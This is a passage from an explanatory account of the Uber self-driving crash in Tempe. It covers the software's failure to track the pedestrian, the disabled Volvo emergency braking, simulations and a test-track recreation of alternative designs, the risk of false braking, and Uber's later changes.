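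The software's poor recognition of the pedestrian was another cause. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. In Uber's later simulation, a revised version recognised her 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Stopping from that distance takes an average deceleration of about 2.3 metres per second squared, a third of the original cap, so with better recognition the caps would probably never have limited the braking.

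The car also had an emergency braking system made by Volvo, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies worried that the two systems' radars would interfere and that the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its system switched on. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's software had detected the emergency. The car avoided her in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

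Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly and that the woman walked in a straight line at a constant speed. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo of the same model and a moving dummy. That car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. This is unusually good evidence about an alternative design, at least for this crash.

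The Tempe crash doesn't show whether immediate hard braking would have been safer across all of Uber's driving. The company's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and a system that often braked for imaginary hazards could have caused other crashes. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's self-driving cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents, including 25 in which another vehicle hit the test car from behind. We can't tell from these totals how many followed sudden braking, but they show why a developer might worry about it.

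After the crash, Uber gradually removed the delay, raised the jerk cap from 5 to 20 and allowed hard braking to reduce an impact. It also worked with Volvo so that their systems could operate together. Uber reported no increase in false alarms that led to hard braking. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result doesn't show how often the revised software would have braked unnecessarily at 45 mph, the previous limit.
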